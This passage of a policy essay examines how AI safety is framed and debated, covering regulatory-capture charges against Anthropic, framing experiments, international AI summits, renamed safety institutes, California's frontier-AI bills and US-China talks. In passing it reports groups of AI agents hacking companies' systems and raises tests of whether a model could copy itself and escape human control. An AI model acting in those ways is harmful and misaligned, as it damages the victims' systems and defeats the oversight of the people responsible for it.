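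Two essays are not much evidence, and Barkett acknowledges that imitation may explain part of the resemblance. The pattern has also changed. In 2024 Altman gave the risks a sentence or two, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 he and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control, and called for shared limits on how intelligent it may become. The claim to be essential has changed less, since Amodei still argues that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be.

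### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei published his plan for legislation on the same day. It would require companies to assess and test their most advanced models, let in outside evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million.

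The cost argument counts against a rule that covers every company, but Amodei's proposed rule would cover only those at the frontier, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A challenger would still have to start paying to comply just as it caught up with them. The exemption for smaller companies might not last, because safety campaigners also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also objects to the evaluators, alleging that METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

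Critics who want stricter rules had warned of a different kind of capture. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, feared that the industry would write a weak federal law that stopped states from passing stronger ones. They cited Washington state, where many campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, but the state passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional.

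Amodei's plan lacks the feature they feared most. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies which comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for this, though it could still lobby for something weaker once there is a bill.

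In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. In November he replied that he had worked on AI's risks since 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its principles. He thinks a pause would be a mistake, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants mandatory rules, because one company that ignored voluntary ones could endanger everybody.

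Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, goes back further in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), to a 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky. Amodei had not yet worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley remembers that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Alexander also points to people who risked or gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic in September 2026.

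So Amodei did not invent the danger to protect Anthropic. But his belief may since have become useful to the company. He says many recruits join because of Anthropic's responsible practices, and a sincere belief that attracts good engineers can also be profitable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. That question does not depend on Amodei's motives, because even an honest executive may be the wrong person to decide how fast AI develops.

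### How to tell a strategy from a belief

Sacks had proposed a test in September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Amodei and Altman that they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. Slowing down would earn them goodwill, he said, but if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies had at that time named a model it would delay. By the end of November Anthropic had postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, and Sacks repeated the charge.

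The test could not have settled much either way. A company that sincerely thinks the race is dangerous may still stay in it, because its rivals would carry on without it. It would then ask for a law that binds everyone, just as a company seeking regulatory capture would. A short delay is weak evidence of sincerity, because a calculating company might accept one when it knows that critics are watching. Suppose a sincere company would delay for six weeks 60% of the time, and a calculating one 30%. Someone who started with even odds should then, after seeing the delay, move to 2 to 1 in favour of sincerity, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the company is calculating.

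Companies' actions would be more informative when their stated beliefs conflict with their commercial interests. For example, Congress could amend a bill requiring safety tests so that the largest companies pay for their smaller rivals' tests. The public would get the same protection, but the fixed costs of testing would no longer keep competitors out. A company worried about catastrophe should accept the amendment, while one hoping to exclude rivals should oppose it. Internal emails would also help if they showed what executives believed before those beliefs became useful to the company.

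The timing of a change of mind can also be revealing. In 2025, according to Brennan and colleagues, OpenAI proposed that all federal requirements on AI companies be voluntary. By late 2026, its founders wanted shared limits. If the Hugging Face break-in changed their minds, they should have become more cautious inside the company as well as in public. If they were responding to new political or commercial conditions, their conduct inside the company may not have changed.

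Without such tests, self-interest can explain anything the companies say, whether they boast about AI or call for restraint, so it can't predict which they will do. Critics have accused the companies of exaggerating AI's power to sell it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the opposite suspicion, that they want to slow down to escape a ruinously expensive race.

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that warnings of extinction are terrible marketing, since they encourage politicians to halt data centres and could have hurt two labs' plans to sell shares. It adds that whistleblowers can expect book deals and podcast appearances. Optimists have interests too, though neither side's interests show who is right. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

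### Sincere but mistaken

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as normal technology, complained in October 2026 that the public was hearing only two stories: that extinction was a real and imminent danger, or that the people warning about it were insincere. Both stories portray those people as geniuses and differ only on whether they are good or evil. Narayanan and Kapoor think the warnings are sincere but wrong, and that they make it harder to keep AI safe.

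They agree that governments neglect catastrophes. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, but even after Covid, governments provided only a fraction of the money. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the possibility of an attack that disables much of the internet. But they see AI as amplifying such dangers, most of which predate it. They therefore object to treating the threat of an AI-designed disease as a problem for alignment researchers, whose work doesn't provide defenses such as vaccine stockpiles.

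If people hold their frames sincerely, exposing their motives is a waste of time, because an honest mistake has to be answered with evidence. Coxon's resignation shows how easily people suspect a plot. So many safety researchers supported the warning at once that outsiders assumed they had coordinated. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the support to frustration. Groups of AI agents had hacked other companies' systems over the summer, the public had barely noticed, and the researchers were eager for a story that would get attention.

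The public barely noticed, they argue, because concern about AI is high but its salience is very low. People say they are worried about AI when asked, but it matters little to them compared with everything else. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of people name AI, or advances in technology generally, as the most important problem, and many of them are probably thinking of a data centre near their home.

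A politician can safely ignore a worry that most voters share but few will vote on, which gives more influence to the companies and campaigners who follow a bill line by line. This low salience makes it more plausible that frames are a cover for interests. But it also makes extinction warnings look like a poor way to win over the public. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, reports that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as job disruption.

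### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of the industry often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI companies are causing now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Unlike most claims about motives, the claim that this talk distracts people can be tested with an experiment.

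*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one of three topics: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

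| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points, in the second experiment, fits the claim about distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their results for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The fall then narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The two effects on existential harm passed the threshold, as did the first rise in the immediate-harm rating. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential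 ones, whichever headlines they had read.

So people who read about extinction do not seem to stop worrying about discrimination, at least in the few minutes after reading five headlines. But participants were rating their concern and could give every harm a high score, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. The AI researcher Blake Richards argues that politicians remember only a few items from any briefing, and that extinction will always be one of them, perhaps displacing a warning about biased mortgage decisions. Legislators could do this even if no voter's opinion changed. Hoes herself, in a statement from the University of Zurich, says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

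Institutions' record after the first wave of extinction warnings, in spring 2023, is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. But at the British summit that November, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. Coxon's resignation also got far more coverage than the summer's hacks, though editors might have ignored the hacks even if there had been no resignation.

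None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. To find out, researchers could compare how hearings and grants changed after a burst of coverage of extinction risk with how they changed over the same period in a country with lighter coverage.

### Open contest instead of consensus

Anyone who thinks that interests drive the dispute will expect little from a shared frame of reference, and may distrust the people who offer one. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and other books that every consensus rests on power and excludes somebody, and that calling it simply reasonable hides the exclusion. She proposes agonism, in which opponents treat each other as adversaries rather than enemies. They openly try to defeat each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Both sides accept liberty and equality as principles but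 disagree about what these require, and both know that the loser may win next time.

In AI policy, an agonist would stop looking for a definition of safety that Anthropic, Nvidia and a translators' union could all accept. Each would say what it stood to gain, and elected politicians would choose between them. Barkett similarly recommends forums where companies must present their interests as interests, on equal terms with everyone else's. Congress already has some of this conflict. While Sacks says that Amodei's plan goes too far, Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Bernie Sanders to do it, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

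Deliberative democrats, who think political decisions should come from public reasoning among equals, reply that Mouffe relies on more agreement than she admits. The adversaries in her theory need common principles before they can fight fairly, and she could not object to exclusion without some idea of fair inclusion. Deliberation also doesn't have to end with everyone wanting the same thing. John Dryzek, a critic of agonism, settles for meta-consensus, or agreement on which positions are legitimate. An open contest also favours whoever fights best, so if Stone is right about how much better industry is at framing, industry's critics should hesitate before choosing more fighting as a remedy.

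The social theorist Jon Elster gave an answer that holds even if everybody is insincere. People who argue in public have to present what they want as good for others, and then find it awkward to drop the argument when it stops suiting them. Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Whatever his motives, his critics can now ask what evidence would convince him and hold him to the answer. Sacks did much the same in September when he took the two executives at their word and told them to go ahead.

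## How mismatched premises have affected policy talks

People can hold their opponents to their public arguments only if both sides are discussing the same question, and Appraise concluded that the two sides in AI policy often aren't. If this mismatch is why talks fail, talks should go worse when the parties' premises are further apart. Governments have held enough talks since 2023 for a rough check, although money, power and timing also varied between meetings.

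### Four summits under four titles

In November 2023, the British government hosted about 150 people at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. It asked them how the most capable models might cause serious harm and how to test for it, a question based on the technical interpretation of AI safety. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration.

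Supporters of either reading of AI safety could have signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" and also warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports the disagreement more openly. Some participants thought that AI's wider effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and participants disagreed about which risks should come first. The premises already differed at Bletchley Park, but countries could sign the declaration without ranking the risks. Several governments and companies even agreed on a practical step, that states would help test new models before release.

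The word "safety" was dropped from the AI summit's title before Donald Trump returned to office. South Korea removed it for the next summit, in May 2024, and made innovation and inclusion core themes (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). France then called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. In a podcast interview quoted in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), the French envoy, Anne Bouverot, said, "Safety, we also think, has a tendency to focus on the risks", and that this kept people from "being on the front foot". She also said that, after two summits, France wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

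France had commercial reasons too. It had tried to loosen the European Union's AI Act, partly to protect Mistral, a French company worth over $6 billion by the time of the summit. President Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment. Carnegie had warned the previous July that France would have to convince other countries that it was doing more than protecting its own companies. Bouverot may have been sincere, but a government that cared only about Mistral could have chosen the same title.

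The change had practical effects. Speakers on security threats and company safety plans had to present in hotels around Paris, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. In Seoul, AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the official programme included no follow-up, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many companies had kept the promise but none presented its framework at the event. By changing the question, the hosts lost the best opportunity to compare what the companies had done.

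According to CSIS, industry and investors came to show products and find business, while everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". This split was between commercial participants and everyone else, not between the technical and philosophical readings of AI safety. RUSI says that discussion of present harms was also muted, so people worried about discrimination had little more time on the main stage than people worried about extinction.

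The philosophical reading had more influence on the text. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) promised to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration and study AI's effects on jobs and energy use. It gave safety one short paragraph, which praised the earlier summits. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the move away from AI safety but, as its title suggests, not the outcome as a whole.

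### Who signed, and why

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at the Paris AI Action Summit. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, the US vice-president (Vance, 2025) told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. The US government gave no official reason for refusing, but CSIS reports that it disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment.

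Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the government's original explanation that the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal with harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. Many commentators suspected Britain was following Washington's lead to avoid tariffs. Downing Street denied this, and Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also suggests looking for domestic reasons.

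India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, explained that it wanted to move from "aspirational frameworks toward concrete, measurable impact", especially for poorer countries. Indian officials worried that a few countries and companies would control AI. The resulting declaration was non-binding, and this time the United States signed. A year apart, the same American administration had made opposite decisions:

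| Summit | Title | US endorsed the declaration | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, Hung (2025) attributes the lack of progress to people discussing AI safety "in fundamentally different ways", and thinks this discourages cooperation. The signatures don't fit that explanation very well, because the US signed the New Delhi declaration in 2026 even though its premises had not moved any closer to India's. Brookings reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said in New Delhi that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. Fortune (2026) describes the declaration as built around "inclusive"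 AI, an idea the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. But they had also come to New Delhi to promote American AI exports, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and refusing to sign the host's declaration was unlikely to help with that.

Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* lists other possible reasons for the shift away from safety: new governments, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition. Britain and the United States both changed governing parties between the Bletchley Park and Paris summits. The change of government explains the American refusal more simply than a misunderstanding does, since Vance knew what the earlier summits had been about and said he wanted to discuss something else.

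Mismatched premises probably weakened the declarations more than they stopped countries from signing them. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes a meeting on AI governance held in the same week as the New Delhi summit. One participant complained of a "tyranny of small differences", in which people agree on transparency and preventing harm but not on which harms to deal with first. Governments can avoid settling that disagreement by signing a text that doesn't rank the harms. Countries that wanted outside testing of models then had to seek it in smaller pacts, such as the Paris Call of November 2026, which neither the United States nor China signed.

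### Renaming the safety institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. In the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change". The same announcement said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But when the government launched the institute at Bletchley Park, it said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

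Both statements could be true if the institute had never done much about bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues the old name had misled people in a different way, by suggesting that the staff were preoccupied with extinction. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said other parts of his department were already working on bias. He also wrote that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

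So the institute kept the problem that worries people most about superintelligence, even though Lin and colleagues would class it as safety rather than security. It dropped a subject central to the philosophical reading. The AI Now Institute (2025), which criticises the power of AI companies, saw the change as a turn towards defence and national security. The timing also fits the theory that Britain wanted to please Washington, because Vance had just complained in Paris about ideological bias and censorship. But it fits Britain's own account equally well, because the government had wanted more attention to security and had refused to sign for that reason.

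In June 2025, the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would test models under voluntary agreements with companies and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It would resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

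Carvao (2025) sees the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as a real change in priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees the core mission continuing under a new name. They are probably looking at different parts of the agency's work. The agency kept its tests for dangerous abilities, but it also campaigns against foreign regulation, which gives it a reason to be careful about publicising results that would support such regulation.

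### The Senate's Insight Forums

The US Senate tried harder than the summits to bring everyone together. Between September and December 2023, Democratic Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans hosted nine AI Insight Forums. The more than 150 participants included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, union leaders, civil rights campaigners and researchers. Deborah Raji, who had applied the technical vocabulary of 2016 to real accidents, attended the first meeting with Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Schumer asked everyone there whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands.

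Support for "regulating AI" looked like common ground, but the phrase could have meant a licence for superintelligent systems to one person and a ban on biased hiring software to another. The later forums did little to clarify what people meant. They had dedicated sessions on workers, elections, privacy, copyright, national security and "doomsday scenarios", so each group could explain its own problem to senators without having to say what it would give up to solve another group's.

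In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence, and otherwise mostly encouraged the Senate's committees to consider legislation. Campaigners replied with a "shadow report" that accused the senators of neglecting the public interest. Research spending was easy to agree on because people who want safer, fairer or faster AI can all hope to receive some of it.

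But Congress passes few technology laws even when everybody understands the question. It had tried for years to pass a general privacy law and failed, partly because the parties disagreed about whether the law should override state laws and whether people could sue under it. In 2024 the Republicans controlled the House, the Democrats controlled the Senate and an election was coming, so even a well-understood AI bill would probably have failed.

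The format didn't help either. Schumer closed the forums to the press and public, and senators from both parties complained that they couldn't question the executives directly at the first one. Asking opponents to state each other's case, as the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration had to, would have better tested whether misunderstanding was the obstacle.

### Washington and San Francisco

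Rinehart (2024) says in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* that Washington and San Francisco have different AI cultures. People in Washington talk about the scope of regulation, legislation and lawsuits, while people in San Francisco talk about safety, risk and alignment. Rinehart thinks that technologists don't understand law, and that this is even more true than the usual complaint that politicians don't understand technology.

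Rinehart's evidence comes from about a dozen conversations over a year with people loosely connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, or to related groups. Nearly all of them wanted regulation because they feared an existential catastrophe. Only one knew that restrictions on AI might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and he had learned it from Rinehart's work. Rinehart also searched two of the movement's main websites for court cases that might affect a pause in AI development and found no mention of them.

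This is decent evidence that one group of campaigners had neglected constitutional law, but weak evidence about two cities. Rinehart was talking to newcomers to policy, who presumably knew less law than a San Francisco technology company's lawyers. He also favours faster progress in AI, and the legal problem he thought they had missed counted against their proposals. His example was SB 1047, a California bill he thought the courts would probably strike down. People within San Francisco were themselves divided over that bill.

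### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent the most powerful AI models from causing mass casualties or enormous damage. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Well-known AI researchers also disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li argued publicly against it, while Yoshua Bengio supported it.

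Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by where people used them. It would have placed strict rules on a large model doing something trivial but exempted a small model making decisions in a hospital. He feared that this would give the public a false sense of security. His main objection resembles Dobbe's objection to judging a general-purpose model without knowing its use, though many of the companies that opposed the bill would dislike Dobbe's remedy even more.

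Before the state tried again, Newsom asked three experts, including Li, for a report on how to govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) did not support or oppose any bill. The team published a draft in March 2025 and collected comments before finishing the report in June. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous AI is, both reviewed the draft, and Raji helped write the report.

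The most useful part of the proposal by Bommasani and colleagues was its account of what should count as evidence. They wanted governments to use both visible harm and theoretical argument, the two kinds of evidence that had divided the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration. They also recommended simulations, tests in which people try to make a system fail, and comparisons with other industries. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. But they also wanted officials to ask about marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

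One proposal separated risks with clear evidence of harm, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from those with growing but uncertain evidence, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control. For the uncertain risks, it recommended policies that would produce more evidence. Companies could publish more about their models, protect employees who report dangers and let outsiders run tests, and a reporting system could collect information on harm after release. People could want this evidence whether they expected a catastrophe or doubted it.

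The report comes close to a shared frame of reference, but Bommasani and colleagues made that easier by leaving out AI's effects on work and the environmental effects of data centres. They focused on the most advanced models because they understood Newsom to have asked for that. Somebody whose main worry was unemployment would have found little in it to discuss. The report did more to bring together people who disagreed about how dangerous the technology is than people who disagreed about what the problem is.

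Wiener had already started a new bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. After the report came out he added rules on transparency, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The law's opening findings cite the working group and repeat several of its principles. It also asks much less of companies than SB 1047 would have done:

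| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations to train, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release | Forbidden if the model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, but the developer must publish a report on the model |
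| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

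For a model that used $200 million of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation, 20 times the limit for one violation of SB 53. More importantly, SB 1047 would have made a company decide whether a model was safe enough to release and answer in court if it decided badly. SB 53 mostly makes a company tell people what it is doing. Several companies had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 added little to their costs. That alone could explain why fewer of them fought it.

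The evidence about AI had also changed. Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That summer, Congress had considered stopping states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1, but the threat gave California politicians a reason to show that a state could regulate AI sensibly.

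New York is a rough comparison. Its legislature passed a bill on the most advanced models in June 2025 without commissioning a report like California's, which experts finished a few days later. So legislators can agree on such a bill without a report. But the governor signed it only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, so California's work may have helped there too.

The report probably did influence the content of SB 53, because Wiener added the transparency rules soon after its publication. It also gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill from the senator whose previous bill he had vetoed. It is harder to show that the report changed anyone's view of the problem. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but it had also cautiously favoured SB 1047. Li may be the best example of someone whose view changed, since she opposed the first bill and then helped to lead a report that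 accepted the case for some regulation of the most advanced models. But she had never opposed all regulation, so even she may have changed her mind about the remedy rather than the danger.

The report's ideas had less success where they would have cost companies more. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party evaluation a key instrument, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. A shared frame may have helped people discuss which rules would be useful, but which ones became law still depended on bargaining.

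### China and the United States

In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks that American safety experts too often assume that China shares their fears. He wrote this in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown. Chinese leaders worry more about political and social order. They don't want deepfakes of politicians, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, or a mass movement that could bring down the Communist Party. They also worry about children's safety and psychological dependence on chatbots. China requires companies to register most new public models and put them through tests before release.

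An American and a Chinese official could thus both support compulsory testing but have very different tests in mind. The American would want to know whether a model could copy itself and escape, and the Chinese official whether it would criticise the party. Many supporters of the philosophical reading would also object to China's tests, even though those tests deal with AI's effects on society.

Chan attributes much of the difference to forecasts. The leading American companies think that recursive self-improvement may soon take off, while Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and think it is a long way off. If so, American export controls may be helping to keep China relaxed about the danger that many American researchers fear most. China's companies are also behind, and a slowdown that applied equally to everyone could make their disadvantage permanent, so a Chinese official could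 understand Amodei's argument perfectly and still refuse.

The gap had also started to narrow. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, the head of China's main security agency warned that AI could help adversaries attack critical infrastructure. State media widely covered the break-in at Hugging Face, and President Xi mentioned "loss of control" in July. China had accepted similar language before, in the Bletchley Declaration and, as Neuillé notes, in a joint declaration with France in May 2024. These events suggest the two governments can recognise each other's worries when an incident makes them concrete.

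Chan advised starting with how each country sees the risks and leaving arguments about a treaty or a global slowdown until later. He warned that without some basic understanding the two powers were "bound to talk past each other". But he also described a problem that understanding would not remove, which is that each country fears, probably rightly, that the other will use AI to improve its weapons. If China better understood what an American model could do to its power grid, it might be less willing to slow its own research.

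Presidents Trump and Xi discussed joint guardrails for AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two sides described them differently afterwards. A guardrail could be a promise not to use AI against each other's power stations, a test for models that might escape human control, or a limit on what chatbots may say about the Chinese Communist Party. Two governments could agree to "guardrails" while worrying about different things.

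The two countries may have understood each other and still described the talks differently. Leaders often do this because they have different audiences at home, and vague wording lets each of them claim success. A published list of tests for both countries to run would be better evidence of a shared premise than either side's account.

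## Preparing a discussion before rules are debated

Trump and Xi might have given more similar accounts of the Shenzhen talks if their officials had first agreed on what "guardrail" meant. Public affairs specialists, mediators and policy analysts all have methods for this kind of preparation before rules are negotiated, though researchers have tested some much better than others.

According to Appraise, a constructive debate about AI safety needs trust and good will, participants who all feel heard, and a common frame of reference. On trust, it cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, which found that 54% of people in Britain rejected the growing use of AI and 16% embraced it, while 66% doubted that people in government understood AI well enough to regulate it. On feeling heard, it cites complaints that the Bletchley Park summit had too few guests from civil society and from businesses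 outside the big technology and AI companies. The third condition comes from its nine interviews.

This evidence suggests that the conditions were missing in 2024, but not that a debate fails without them. Appraise bases the second claim on its founders' decades of experience in public affairs. They have seen many debates go wrong, but they rarely see how the same debate would have gone with better preparation. Trust may also be partly a result of good preparation, since rivals who distrust each other have still held useful technical talks.

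### Asking people separately first

Mediators often begin by talking to the parties one at a time. Lawrence Susskind, a professor of urban planning at MIT who helped develop the practice, calls this a conflict assessment. A neutral interviewer asks each party in confidence what worries them, what they would need from an agreement and who else should have a say. The interviewer then writes a summary of the views without naming who holds them, and everyone gets a chance to correct it. The interviewer waits until then to recommend whether to hold a meeting, whom to invite and what to discuss.

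In the dispute over the AI model that ranks housing applications, an interviewer would learn in advance that the engineer was thinking about tests and the tenants' adviser about explanations. The department could then invite them to discuss whether it should use a ranking it can't explain, rather than whether the model is safe. Private interviews should suit AI policy particularly well, because the podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues left about 40% of their definitions and value premises unsaid, and an interviewer can ask people to state theirs.

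At least two projects have already done this kind of interviewing in AI safety. *Big Picture AI Safety* draws on 17 interviews with specialists, because many of their ideas existed only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations. Appraise also used interviews to identify its two conversations. Neither project tried to broker an agreement, so they show that interviews can map a disagreement, but not that mapping it helps anyone settle it.

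The International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss-based organisation that advises on risk policy, first published its risk framework in 2005. The framework begins with a formal framing stage called pre-assessment, in which officials and interested groups establish what each of them regards as the problem, look for early warnings and choose the scientific conventions for the later work. Experts estimate the risk only after that, and they study people's concerns alongside the physical harm. In the housing case, pre-assessment would settle whether an unexplained decision counts as a harm before the engineer tested for harms. The council recommends this order of work, but that does not show that it works best.

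### Agreeing on words, or on how they differ

The best-known precedent for a diplomatic glossary comes from nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) agreed in 2009 to write one together and published it in 2015. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, it grew out of an earlier American and Chinese list of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The second edition, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), added 60 terms. According to its foreword, the glossary has no legal status and does not commit any country to anything.

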